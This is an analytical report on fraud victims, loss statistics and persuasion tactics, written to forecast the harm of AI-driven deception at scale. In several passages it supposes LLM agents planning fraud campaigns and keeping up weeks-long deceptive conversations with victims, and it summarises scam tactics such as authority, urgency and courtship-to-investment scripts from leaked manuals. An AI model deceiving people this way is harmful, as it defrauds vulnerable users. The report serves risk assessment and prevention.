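# What research on fraud victims predicts about AI-driven persuasion and deception at scale

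## What the three kinds of fraud are and how losses are counted

Fraud is deceiving a person into handing over money or valuable information. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, treats a scam as one method of committing fraud, but researchers often use the two words interchangeably. Criminologists, psychologists and consumer agencies have studied fraud victims for decades, asking who pays, what persuades them and which measures reduce the damage. Their findings matter for artificial intelligence because much fraud consists of conversation, and AI systems can now converse fluently with strangers. A forecast of the harm from automated deception has to start from what fraud already looks like and costs. Published estimates of its cost range from $16 billion a year in the United States to more than $5 trillion worldwide.

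### Advance-fee, romance and pretext fraud

In advance-fee fraud, the victim pays fees up front for a promised prize, inheritance, loan or share of a fortune that never comes. For example, a fraudster tells a man he has won a lottery, collects a "release tax", and then says he must pay customs too.

In romance fraud, the offender builds a false intimate relationship and then asks for money. The Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms* mentions a retired engineer, Mr. Lee, who was told he had to marry his new girlfriend before she could receive an inheritance.

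In pretext fraud, the offender poses as a bank, official, employer, relative or technician to get a payment or information. One woman interviewed for Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) had posted online that two of her cats were missing. A caller who claimed to be from the sheriff's department transferred her to a supposed emergency vet, who asked for about $780 for surgery. Her husband called the real police and learned it was a scam.

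Actual cases mix these kinds, as the inheritance in Mr. Lee's story suggests. The most expensive mixture is romance baiting, also called pig butchering, in which a romance or false friendship leads the victim into a fake investment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* describes how cryptocurrency investment fraud, the wider category that includes most romance baiting, usually proceeds. Offenders make contact by text message, social media, advertisement or dating app and soon move the conversation to a messaging service. They steer the victim to a fake trading platform, display invented profits and offer loans to encourage larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, they demand taxes and fees, which amounts to an advance-fee fraud added at the end.

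### The stages, and where AI could act

The three stages of that sequence are contact, trust-building and extraction. They can take months in a romance scam or ten minutes in a fake call from a bank. Forecasters have to specify which stage AI changes, because the same improvement produces very different losses at different stages.

The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA), a non-profit with corporate members, surveyed 58,900 adults in 42 markets for its *Global State of Scams* (2026). Over 12 months, 75% encountered a scam, 35% interacted with a scammer and 9% lost money. So 47% of those who encountered a scam interacted with a scammer, and 26% of those who interacted lost money. (A press release published by IT Business Net as *Global Scams Remain Widespread* (2026) puts encounters at nearly two in three, which would raise the 47% to about 54%.) If AI made offenders twice as good at turning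 an interaction into a payment and nothing else changed, 0.75 × 0.47 × 0.52, or 18% of adults, would lose money in a year, double the present share. If AI instead improved only contact, so much that every adult encountered a scam, the share would be 1.00 × 0.47 × 0.26, or 12%. This increase is smaller because most adults already encounter scams, which leaves little room for offenders to reach more people. The 12% estimate leaves out the effect of reaching the same person more often, and it assumes that people whom offenders do not reach today would respond like the rest.

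Exposure and susceptibility are easy to confuse. Exposure is how often fraud attempts reach a person, and susceptibility is how likely that person is to comply once reached. Susceptibility differs greatly depending on whether it is measured per year or per attempt. In Gallup's survey, 41% of US adults, or about 110 million people, reported at least one attempt a day. That amounts to at least 40 billion attempts a year. There were roughly 15 million victims, so no more than about one attempt in 2,600 succeeded. A test in which an AI system deceives 10% of its subjects with a single message is therefore far from ordinary conditions, where most attempts are crude and most recipients ignore them.

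Compliance means doing what the offender asks, whatever the victim believes. A woman in her twenties told Gallup that she hesitated when a fake vehicle-registration site asked for her bank details, but entered them because she had paid that way before. Compliance does not always lead to a loss, because a bank may stop or return the payment. However, two-thirds of the victims in Gallup's survey recovered nothing.

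Large language model (LLM) agents are the technology most likely to affect trust-building. An LLM is a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A chatbot uses an LLM to answer one message and then waits for the next. In an agent, a surrounding program gives the model a goal, a record of events so far and tools, such as the ability to send messages or search the web. The model chooses the next step, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats without a person writing each step. One agent could keep up a conversation for weeks, and one operator could run many copies. INTERPOL (2026) warns that such systems can plan and execute entire fraud campaigns, but gives no count of campaigns run this way.

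### What the American totals count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Some of these complaints are not about fraud, since IC3 also takes reports of data breaches, ransomware and harassment. The FBI classes 452,868 of them, with losses of $17.7 billion, as cyber-enabled fraud, but that class includes extortion, which often works by threat alone. The table sorts the main categories by kind of fraud, though the fit is approximate.

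| Kind of fraud | FBI category | Complaints | Reported loss | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance-fee | Advanced fee | 7,762 | $156 million | $20,100 |
| Advance-fee | Lottery, sweepstakes, inheritance | 5,623 | $194 million | $34,500 |
| Romance | Confidence/romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |
| Pretext | Business email compromise (often a false request from a boss or supplier) | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
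| Pretext | Tech/customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Pretext | Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 |
| Investment, including romance baiting | Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |

The advance-fee categories account for less than 2% of all reported losses. The romance figure almost certainly understates what offenders take through false affection, because romance baiting ends in a fake investment and a complaint about it can easily be counted as investment fraud. Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounts for $7.2 billion, but the FBI does not say how much of that began with a courtship and how much with an advertisement or an investment group. Complaints that mention AI are tagged separately across these categories and account for $893 million.

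The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps a second count. Consumers filed 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Investment scams made up $7.9 billion of this and impostor scams $3.5 billion. The FTC's database draws on nearly 180 contributors, including the FBI's IC3, so adding the two totals would count some losses twice.

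In January and February 2026, Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults from its randomly recruited panel, so its estimate doesn't depend on victims filing complaints. It defined a scam as being deceived into losing money, and counted identity theft and card fraud only if someone had tricked the victim personally. About 5.8% said they had lost money this way in 2025. Applied to 267.2 million adults, that is about 15.5 million people (Gallup's headline figure is 15.1 million). At a mean loss of $4,371, the total is $68 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion.

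### Why complaints and surveys disagree

Gallup's central estimate is more than four times the FTC's total, mostly because of underreporting. Victims reported only 13% of the scams in the survey to the FTC or federal law enforcement, though they reported 79% to at least one organisation, most often a bank. Among victims who reported to nobody, 75% thought reporting would not get the money back and 58% were unsure where to report.

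People report large losses more often than small ones, so dividing the reported dollars by 13% would overstate total losses. According to Gallup, federal agencies received reports of 3% of scams under $125, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more. Because most of the money is lost in large scams, we would expect about 20% of the dollars to be reported. The FTC's $15.9 billion is close to that, at 23% of Gallup's $68 billion.

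Estimates that skip this adjustment are much higher. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) started from the FBI's figures and estimated the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, 7.1 times the reported total. Its estimate for cryptocurrency losses, $80.7 billion, is also 7.1 times the reported $11.4 billion. Using the same multiple for all losses assumes that people who lost $100,000 in cryptocurrency report it as often as people who lost $100 to a fake shop, which Gallup's figures contradict. The FTC has said that losses in 2024 "could be as high as $195.9 billion", about sixteen times what consumers reported that year. It cites a 2021 study by K. B. Anderson in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. GASA's *Scams Surge Across the U.S* (2026) found that 40% of Americans who lost money reported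 it to authorities. These two rates imply that the number of victims is between 2.5 and 21 times the number of reports.

Surveys have a weakness too, because a few people determine the total. Half the scams in Gallup's survey cost $500 or less. About 300 respondents were victims themselves, and each represents roughly 50,000 Americans. If one of them had reported a loss of $300,000, the mean would rise by $1,000 and the national estimate by about $15 billion, which is nearly as much as the FTC's entire count. The survey also recorded only the costliest scam in each household, which lowers the estimate.

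Similar totals from two surveys can also mislead. GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2025) put US losses at $64.8 billion, close to Gallup's estimate. But it estimated four times as many victims (59.6 million) and a quarter of the mean loss ($1,087), and these differences happen to cancel. GASA used an online panel, included identity theft among its scam types and removed at least the top 2% of reported amounts. The American respondents answered in February and March 2025 about the previous 12 months, so the figure mostly describes 2024.

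Prevalence figures change just as much with the definition used. In Gallup's survey, 24% of adults had ever lost money to a scammer. About three in ten had lost money or personal information in the AP-NORC poll reported in Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026). A survey by AARP (2026), the American organisation for older people, counted stolen money and any fraudulent use of sensitive information, and found a prevalence of 38%.

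### The global estimates

In its March 2026 threat assessment, INTERPOL wrote that "one estimate suggests that global losses in 2025 totaled $442 billion", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. The wording shows that the estimate is not INTERPOL's own, and the figure matches the total in GASA's 2025 survey of 46,000 adults. GASA multiplied the share of respondents who lost money by the adult population and by the mean loss. Its total covers only 42 markets.

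A year earlier GASA had announced $1.03 trillion, according to European Business Magazine's *Global Anti-Scam Alliance and Feedzai Unveil 2024 Global State of Scams Report* (2024). The newer figure is lower because it covered only the markets surveyed and cut the highest amounts, while the older one extrapolated to the whole world's population. GASA changed its method again for 2026. According to its *Measuring What Matters*, respondents now answer separately about encountering a scam, interacting and losing money, and they confirm large amounts a second time. Analysts discard losses above a household's annual income unless the respondent can account for them. The share of adults who lost money in a year fell from 23% in the 2025 survey to 9% in the 2026 one, probably more because the questions changed than because offenders became less active. If so, the $442 billion estimate counts too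 many victims, but it also counts too few very large losses and leaves out most countries, so nobody knows whether it is too high or too low.

Regional figures suggest that the order of magnitude is right. A UN report put losses to transnational online scams in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand at up to $114.1 billion in 2025, according to The Daily Star's *Scam losses in Asian regions up to $114 billion in 2025* (2026). GASA's estimate for Asia, reported in CNA's *Scam losses across Asia estimated at US$136.5b in past year* (2026), is similar, though it covers different countries. The $442 billion figure therefore supports the claim that consumers lose hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but it can't be used to show a trend, because the method keeps changing, or to rank countries, because GASA trimmed more of the extreme answers in some countries than in others.

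The figure of more than $5 trillion a year comes from a 2026 review of fraud psychology by Yaniv Hanoch and colleagues. The Association for Psychological Science repeats it without explaining how it was calculated. It is too large to be the total that individuals lose to scams. That would be about $860 a year for each of the world's roughly 5.8 billion adults. Gallup's estimate is $254 per American adult, and most of the world is far poorer than the United States. The figure resembles one in Jim Gee and Mark Button's *The Financial Cost of Fraud* (2019), which applied the average share of spending that organisations lose to fraud and error, about 6%, to world GDP. If the review's figure comes from that calculation, it mostly covers padded invoices, false claims and payroll abuse. Either way, it is not a suitable basis for forecasting how much AI systems could take from people by deceiving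 them.

Gallup's $68 billion is the best available baseline for such a forecast in the United States, provided it is reported with its interval. Forecasters can then use the FBI's categories to divide the total roughly by kind of fraud, with some allowance for the types that victims seldom report. The width of the interval also limits what we can learn from later national totals. If AI raised American losses by half, to $102 billion, the new figure would still be within Gallup's range for 2025.

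## Estimating who will lose money

Gallup's $68 billion describes a whole country. To forecast who will bear such losses, and how AI might shift them from one group to another, an assessor has to divide the total among people. The starting point is a base rate, the share of a stated population that loses money to a stated kind of fraud in a stated period. The base rate is one part of a longer product:

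expected loss = people × share reached × share of those reached who pay × payments per victim × amount per payment

Few surveys measure the share of people fraud reaches (exposure) separately from the share of those reached who lose money (susceptibility). One exception is a 2015 survey that asked Chinese households whether they had encountered fraud in the past year and, if so, whether they had lost money. *Integrating Individual Factors to Construct Recognition Models of Consumer Fraud Victimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) analysed the answers of 36,202 households. Fraud attempts had reached 58.6% of them, and 6.05% of those lost money, so about 3.5% of all households were victims. That base rate alone is a poor guide to what automation would do, because offenders could produce it by reaching every household and persuading 3.5%, or by reaching a tenth of households and persuading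 35%. Cheaper contact would add few victims in the first case but could increase their number up to tenfold in the second.

### What each kind of study can prove

Surveys of the general population can compare victims with everyone else, but victims answer only after they have been scammed. For *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,087 American adults online. Among the quarter who believed most strongly that one person's gain is another's loss, 25% said they had lost money to a scam in the past 12 months, compared with 14% of the quarter who believed it least. The belief may make people easier to deceive, but DeLiema and colleagues acknowledge that being scammed may also have changed some respondents' views. Their overall rate of 19% is more than three times Gallup's 5.8%, no doubt partly because they filled quotas from an online sample while Gallup recruited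 at random. Such a survey can suggest risk factors, but its base rate should not be used in a forecast.

A cohort study measures people first and then records what happens to them. In *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) used the Health and Retirement Study, which has interviewed older Americans every two years since 1992. In 2018 some participants answered six questions about how vulnerable they felt in money matters. Four years later 304 of them answered a question about fraud, and the researchers left out anyone who dated the fraud before 2018. The feeling of vulnerability was therefore measured before the fraud, though something else, such as early cognitive decline, could still have caused both. The design is also slow and inefficient. Of the 1,400 people who received the six questions, only 315 later received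 the one about fraud, and 19 of the final 304 reported being defrauded.

Samples of known victims address a different weakness, that many victims forget, deny or never recognise what happened. US postal inspectors intercept envelopes on their way to fraudsters and record the return addresses. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, sent a survey to 4,081 of these addresses and analysed the replies of 823 people aged 60 or over. More than a third reported no fraud in the past year. This suggests heavy under-reporting, though some of these answers may be accurate, because inspectors had intercepted some of the envelopes up to two years earlier and the person who filled in the survey may not have been the one who sent the money. Because the sample contains no non-victims, it can show what distinguishes people who pay often from people who pay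 rarely, but not what distinguishes either group from people who never pay.

In a staged fraud, researchers approach people with a harmless imitation of a scam and watch how they respond. The researchers know whom they reached and don't depend on anyone's memory. But they can't take people's money, so they observe only the early steps of a fraud and have to guess who would have paid.

### A staged call from a fictitious agency

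The most informative staged test on older adults took place in and around Chicago in late 2021. Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, invented a government agency that supposedly protected retirement benefits. They approached 644 members of a long-running study of ageing, whose average age was 85.6. Each person was due two letters and two phone calls from a live agent, and the 223 with a known email address also got two emails. The fake agency claimed that someone had made suspicious changes to the person's account, which it needed to verify. An ethics board approved the deception, and the participants didn't know it was a test.

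| Response | People | Share of all 644 |
|---|---|---|
| Never answered or called back | 441 | 68.5% |
| Spoke to the agent but was sceptical and gave nothing away | 97 | 15.1% |
| Spoke without scepticism or gave information ("converted") | 106 | 16.4% |

The 16.4% conversion rate includes everyone the researchers tried to reach. Of the 203 people who spoke to the agent, 52% converted. Of the 17 who called the agency themselves after a letter or email, 12 converted.

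Conversion is an imprecise measure of who would lose money, because it includes people who only confirmed that they had not changed their account, which a sensible person might also tell a real agency. About 12% of the 644 participants shared personal information, and close to 5% gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The 5% figure is the best of these for forecasting harm, because those people gave something an offender could use. Yu and colleagues argue that their rates are too low, since the agent applied no pressure, the agency did not exist and the participants were unusually well educated. That is plausible for the early steps, but a request for money would have put some people on their guard, and volunteers in a study of ageing may be readier than others to talk to an official-sounding caller.

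The figures are also far above the one success in 2,600 attempts that Gallup's survey implied, but the two are compatible because the researchers contacted each person several times with a tailored story and counted engagement rather than losses.

### The dispute over age

Across all consumer frauds taken together, the surveys available to Ross and colleagues (2014) suggested that older people lost money less often than other adults, contrary to the popular opinion that fraud mainly happens to the old. In *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion*, they considered these surveys too flawed to settle the matter in either direction. They also challenged psychologists' inference that older people must fall for fraud more often because laboratory studies show that some mental abilities decline with age. Everyday life changes with age too, they argued. Older people have more experience, buy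 different things and take different risks, and any of these could protect them.

Later surveys mostly agree with earlier ones. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent review of the field, cites an American survey and a European one with nearly 30,000 respondents. Both found the most victims between the ages of 35 and 54. In England and Wales the peak was between 45 and 54. The review also gives reasons to distrust this pattern. Older victims may hide a loss because they fear for their independence, some never realise they were deceived, and many studies exclude people with dementia.

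Offenders' own files avoid that problem. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025) describes four databases that postal inspectors seized from mail frauds operating between 1999 and 2018. Two of the operations ran fake sweepstakes and lotteries, and two sold fake psychic readings. The databases list 1,383,755 victims in total. The offenders had recorded birth dates for 960,295 of them, whose average age at the first payment was 61, with 57% aged 60 or older. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (2024), an analysis of the same records, found that victims in their seventies and eighties were 9% more likely to pay again than those in their fifties, while victims under 30 were 24% less likely.

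Like the surveys, these files give a skewed picture of victims. They cover postal lotteries and clairvoyants, whereas a database from a chain of fake online shops would probably contain much younger people. They also list payments but not attempts, so older people may appear more often because offenders wrote to them more often.

Separating exposure from susceptibility resolves much of the contradiction. In the Chinese data, older people were less likely to encounter fraud but more likely to lose money when they did. *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?* reports a similar split in a telephone survey of 2,000 people over 60 in Arizona and Florida. Men and better-educated people experienced more fraud attempts, while the oldest respondents and members of minorities were more likely to become victims. The age effects are small, however. Among the Chinese households that had encountered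 fraud, age accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in who lost money.

It is less controversial that older victims lose more money. Hanoch and colleagues cite median losses in American complaints for 2024 of $1,450 for people aged 80 and over, compared with $450 to $500 for those between 20 and 59. In the mail-fraud files, people in their eighties made up just under 15% of victims but lost nearly 30% of the money, about 2.4 times as much per person as other victims.

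In the Health and Retirement Study, the share of participants who said they had been victims of fraud in the previous five years rose from 5.0% in 2008 (347 of 6,920) to 10.2% in 2022 (448 of 4,380). Because the study has no young participants, it can't show whether older people are defrauded more often than younger people. The question didn't define fraud, so some respondents may have counted attempts that failed. Spread evenly, 10.2% over five years is about 2% a year, roughly a third of Gallup's rate for all adults. Participants may have forgotten some frauds, or older people may be defrauded less often. The doubling is more useful than the level because it comes from repeated questioning within one study, although greater public awareness of fraud could account for part of it.

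Findings about age can depend on small differences in method. In the survey of known mail-fraud victims, respondents in their seventies and eighties reported no more incidents than those in their sixties. But DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Do older adults’ “routine activities” increase fraud risk?*, found that older age was associated with more fraud. They included respondents of all ages and counted different types of fraud rather than incidents.

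A forecaster can use age with some confidence to adjust estimates of how much victims will lose. Age is much weaker evidence of who will comply, and it is little help in predicting who will be a victim of fraud in general, because that depends so much on which frauds offenders are sending to whom.

### Risk factors that recur

Several studies link loneliness to fraud. Among the known victims aged 60 or over, each additional point on a three-point loneliness scale was associated with 46% more incidents. Living with others and frequent contact with friends or family made no difference, so feeling lonely seems to matter, not the number of people around. In *Does One Size Fit All?*, DeLiema, Li and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,375 people who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. Lonely people were more likely to respond to scams that promised a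 reward, and more likely to lose money to threats and fake purchases.

The staged test found no link with loneliness, which averaged 2.3 among people who never answered, 2.2 among the sceptics and 2.3 among those who converted. A brief call about a benefits account offers no companionship, so loneliness may be irrelevant to that pretext. But the studies that did find a link all relied on people describing their feelings after a fraud, and losing one's savings can itself be isolating. Until a cohort study measures loneliness first and then records each type of fraud, forecasters should expect loneliness to matter for romance fraud and treat its role in other frauds as doubtful.

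The direction of causation is also unclear for financial fragility, which usually means being unable to find $2,000 in an emergency. Among the known victims, fragile respondents reported 30% more incidents. Poverty may make a promised windfall more attractive, but fraud also makes people poor. In the Better Business Bureau sample, fragile people were more likely to lose money to promised rewards and less likely to respond to threats. This pattern makes sense if fragility affects susceptibility, so it is a hint that the effect is real.

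Evidence on risk-taking is more mixed. Known victims who bought lottery tickets or scratch cards reported up to 50% more incidents than those who didn't. Victims more willing to gamble with money also reported more incidents, but the increase was smaller. Several studies in the review by Hanoch and colleagues found no link between risk-taking and fraud. In two experiments they describe, how risky and how rewarding the particular offer seemed predicted people's interest better. A general taste for risk may matter less than an offender's ability to make an offer look safe.

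Having heard of a scam before is the most consistent protection against it. In the Better Business Bureau sample, it reduced vulnerability to every type of scam, by as much as 86%. In the staged test, low awareness of scams was the clearest difference between those who converted and everyone else. *In their own words*, a survey of victims and near victims, found that 15.3% of people who drew on knowledge of fraud during an attempt became victims, compared with 35.6% of those who did not.

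These comparisons probably exaggerate the benefit, because people who report a failed scam have by definition recognised it and tend to say they knew about such scams. There is also limited room for further gains. *In their own words* reports an overall rate of 17.9% among people who had faced a fraud attempt, which implies that about 87% of them were already using some knowledge. Even if knowledge caused the whole difference and everyone else acquired it, the rate would fall only to 15.3%. Trials that assign fraud education at random are a better test of cause.

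### Factors that depend on the type of fraud

Education is the clearest example of a factor whose effect reverses between types of fraud. In the Better Business Bureau sample, people who had attended college were less likely to respond to phishing, in which an offender imitates a trusted organisation to obtain information. But they were more likely to lose money to promised rewards, a category that includes advance-fee, romance and investment fraud. One explanation is that more educated people tend to have higher incomes, which give them more money to invest and attract offenders. The telephone survey in Arizona and Florida fits this explanation, since more educated people there were targeted more often but were no more likely to become victims.

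The difference between men and women also depends on the type of fraud. Men lost money to scams that promised a reward more often than women did, and several studies in the review found more men among the victims of investment fraud. A review of romance fraud found more women among the victims. A Dutch survey of nearly 3,000 people found no difference between the sexes when averaged over all types of fraud.

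Hanoch and colleagues list studies in which financial literacy lowered the risk of fraud, raised it or had no effect. Overconfidence may explain why financial knowledge protects people so unreliably. In the Better Business Bureau sample, people who rated themselves as good with everyday finances were more likely to lose money to scams that used threats. Knowing about interest rates is little help against a caller posing as a police officer, and people who are sure of their own judgement may be less likely to seek a second opinion.

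Risk factors may also increase each other's effects. *Psychological, social, and health-related factors predict risk for financial exploitation* (2025) reports three surveys with 1,918 participants in total. Risk was greatest among people who had both low socioeconomic status and difficulty managing their emotions. An assessor who adds up effects from separate studies will miss combinations like this. Adding effects across types of fraud is worse, because some factors, such as education, have opposite effects on different types, and these cancel out in an average that doesn't fit any of them.

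### How little a profile predicts

A strong risk factor can still be poor at identifying victims. In the cohort study by Leguizamon and colleagues, each extra point on the vulnerability scale, which runs from 6 to 18, multiplied the odds of later fraud by 1.62. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A person with a 10.2% risk, the figure for the whole Health and Retirement Study in 2022, has odds of 0.114. Someone one point higher on the scale would have odds of 0.184, or a risk of about 16%, so about 84 in a hundred such people would still report no fraud.

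That calculation uses the base rate from a larger group. The 304 people in the prediction study had a lower rate, 6.25%. Their results show what happens when someone uses the scale to flag the highest-scoring third.

| Score in 2018 | Reported fraud in 2022 | Reported none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (10 or more) | 12 | 84 | 96 |
| Low or medium (under 10) | 7 | 201 | 208 |
| Total | 19 | 285 | 304 |

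The scale flagged 12 of the 19 victims, a sensitivity of 63%, and correctly did not flag 201 of the 285 others, a specificity of 71%. But seven out of eight people it flagged reported no fraud. The result is also imprecise because there were so few victims, and the true risk in the flagged group could be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. Whether the scale is accurate enough depends on how the flag is used. Sending a leaflet to 96 people to reach 12 future victims is reasonable, but holding up all their bank transfers would be hard to justify.

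More data about each person doesn't necessarily improve predictions. Xu and colleagues gave a machine-learning model 150 facts about each Chinese household, including income, debts, spending, schooling and attitudes to risk. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen victim above a randomly chosen non-victim. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model scored 0.675 at identifying households that had encountered fraud, and 0.577 at identifying which of those had lost money. The six-question scale scored 0.70, though with 19 cases the uncertainty runs from roughly 0.57 to 0.83.

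Xu and colleagues trained and tested the loss model on equal numbers of victims and non-victims, which makes it look more accurate than it would be in use. The true proportion of victims is 6.05%. At that proportion and the reported error rates, about 8% of the households the model flagged would be victims, so knowing 150 facts about a household would raise the estimate by about two percentage points.

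The profiles may leave out victims' circumstances at the moment an offender contacts them. Hanoch and colleagues cite interviews with victims of gift-card scams who had taken the call while busy at work, just waking up or rushing to an appointment. In a commentary on the review, which the Association for Psychological Science quotes, Jacob Stanley and David Smith urge researchers to "move beyond static profiles" and study how people, settings and technology combine to create moments of weakness. If they are right, repeated attempts raise the chance of success even against people who are usually careful. Suppose someone would comply at only 2% of the moments when an offender might reach them. After 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from the ones they spot, so this is an upper limit.

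### Repeat victims

Whether a person has paid before does stand out in offenders' files. Of the 1.38 million mail-fraud victims, 62% paid more than once, and the average was nearly nine payments. Fewer than one in ten paid more than 20 times, but according to the National Institute of Justice, this group supplied 62% of the revenue. They lost an average of $1,771 each, about 17 times as much as the remaining victims, who lost about $104 each.

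Victims of the psychic frauds sent about $20 the first time and $32 the second, and later payments stayed near that level. Payments became more frequent, with an average gap of 201 days between the first and second but only 20 days among people who had already paid more than 20 times.

The mail intercepted by postal inspectors has the same pattern. The first batch contained 16,903 usable return addresses, only 2,857 of them distinct. *Who Experiences Mass Marketing Fraud in America?* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports between 1 and 168 payments per respondent.

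People who lose money repeatedly may be very susceptible to fraud, or they may receive more letters because a payment shows offenders whom to write to next. We can't separate these explanations using the files, because nobody recorded how many letters each person received. In the staged test, where everyone got the same approach, 6.7% of those who converted had reported an earlier fraud, compared with 8.5% of those who never answered and 12.6% of the sceptics, but these differences are within chance. A past loss may therefore predict future losses largely because offenders contact victims again, in which case cutting off contact would help repeat victims more than advice would.

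Repeat payments also complicate forecasts. A survey that records whether a person lost money in the past year counts someone who paid 30 times as one victim. If AI systems mainly increased the number of payments per victim, prevalence would stay flat while losses rose.

### How wider contact could change who the victims are

Everyone in a sample of past victims is someone whom offenders reached. If AI makes contact and conversation cheap, offenders will reach people whom low exposure used to protect, and those people may differ from past victims. Suppose that offenders now reach 80% of younger adults, of whom 5% pay, and 40% of older adults, of whom 8% pay. (The numbers are invented, and the gap in susceptibility is probably larger than the real one.)

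| | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Lose money now | 0.80 × 5% = 4.0% | 0.40 × 8% = 3.2% |
| Lose money if offenders reach 90% of both groups | 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% | 0.90 × 8% = 7.2% |

A survey today would show that younger adults are at greater risk, but a forecast based on it would direct protection to the wrong group, because exposure changes in this example even though nobody becomes more gullible.

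In the Chinese survey, 41% of households had not been reached by any fraud attempt. They were on average older and poorer than the rest, and more often rural. If offenders had reached all of them and they had lost money at the same rate as the households already reached, the share of all households losing money would have risen from 3.5% to about 6%, and 41% of the victims would have come from the newly reached group.

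The United States has less room for this kind of growth because most adults there already receive scam attempts. But few people have dealt with a patient, attentive swindler who speaks their language well. For a forecast about LLM agents, the relevant exposure is to that kind of conversation, which existing surveys don't measure.

The staged test supports the idea that many people are safe only because nobody gets through to them. Dementia was about as common among those who never answered (14.3%) as among those who converted (14.2%), and much rarer among the sceptics (4.1%). The first round of calls reached 125 people, and the second reached another 61. If those 61 converted at the average rate for people who answered, the second round produced about 31 conversions. A human caller has limited time to keep trying, whereas an automated caller could easily continue. But the people who never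 answered knew more about scams than those who converted, so some of them were presumably ignoring unknown callers on purpose.

A serious objection to the whole prediction is that offenders may prefer to use the new tools on people who have already paid. When one chronic victim brings in as much money as 17 others, an agent that keeps up a warm correspondence with everyone on an old list of victims could be more profitable than one that approaches strangers. Future victims would then closely resemble past ones, and losses would become even more concentrated.

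The evidence that fraudsters concentrate on previous victims comes from postal fraud, where every letter cost money, so it made sense to write to people who had already paid. Cheaper contact weakens that reason but doesn't remove it, and the balance between finding new victims and returning to previous ones is likely to differ by type of fraud. A fake call from a bank usually works only once on the same person, while a lottery fraud can go on for years. Data that follow individual victims over time could distinguish the two patterns. Wider contact should raise the proportion of victims who are paying for the first time, and concentration should raise the number of payments per victim and shorten the gaps between them. Without such data, an assessor should calculate the two cases separately, because an average would understate the number of new victims in the first and the losses per victim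 in the second.

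## Identifying the tactics that make people comply

Offenders have to persuade people to pay, whether those people are new victims or previous ones. Researchers have proposed several accounts of how offenders do this, based mostly on interviews with victims and documents that offenders wrote. Far fewer studies have measured whether a given tactic makes people more likely to comply. Forecasters need those measurements because a tactic can be common in fraud without contributing much to its success.

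### Four accounts of why fraud works

Lea, Fischer and Evans, psychologists at the University of Exeter, wrote *The psychology of scams* (2009) for the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator. They treat paying a fraudster as an error of judgement. Nobody has time to analyse every decision, so people rely on rules of thumb that usually work well enough, such as trusting official letters. Fraudsters create situations in which these rules fail. The report divides the resulting errors into cognitive ones, such as deferring to authority, and motivational ones, such as letting excitement crowd out doubt. The psychologists found that victims often knew more than average about the subject of the scam, such as lotteries or investments. Victims also reported putting more effort into assessing the offer than non-victims did, though this may only mean that non-victims threw the letter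 away unread.

Stajano and Wilson (2009), in *Understanding scam victims*, studied cons that Wilson and two colleagues had carried out on unsuspecting people for a BBC television series, *The Real Hustle*. They reduced several hundred cons to seven principles:

- Distraction: people who concentrate on what they want overlook everything else.
- Social compliance: people obey apparent authority.
- Herd: people feel safe when others seem to take the same risk.
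- Dishonesty: people who have done something illegal hesitate to seek help.
- Deception: things and people are not what they seem.
- Need and greed: strong desires make people easier to manipulate.
- Time: people under time pressure reason less.

Stajano and Wilson later replaced deception, which nearly every scam involves, with kindness, meaning people's willingness to help.

Some victims of romance fraud send money for months, which a single error does not explain. For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 people deceived by romance fraudsters, including some who had lost no money. They had made errors similar to those of other fraud victims, but Whitty also suggested that near wins kept them involved, because victims who believe they have almost got what they wanted carry on, as gamblers do after narrowly losing. Whitty's *Anatomy of the Online Dating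 Romance Scam* divides the crime into five stages, beginning with an attractive profile, grooming and the first requests for money.

Romance baiting adds an investment to the courtship. In *Fake it till you make it*, Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026) analysed 26 leaked manuals for training scammers and matched the tactics in them to seven theories from psychology and communication research. Their model has three stages: contact, trust-building and extraction. During contact, the offender presents an appealing character and learns about the victim's circumstances. During trust-building, the offender becomes a reliable source of affection and describes a future together. During extraction, the offender appeals instead to the victim's wish to be capable, successful and in control.

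| Account | Type of fraud | Evidence | Does it measure compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Fair Trading | Mass-marketed scams, mainly by post | Interviews, scam letters, questionnaires and 10,000 copies of a mock scam | Partly: replies, but no payments |
| Stajano and Wilson | Mostly face-to-face cons | Cons staged for television | Yes, but without a comparison group |
| Whitty | Romance fraud | 20 interviews | No |
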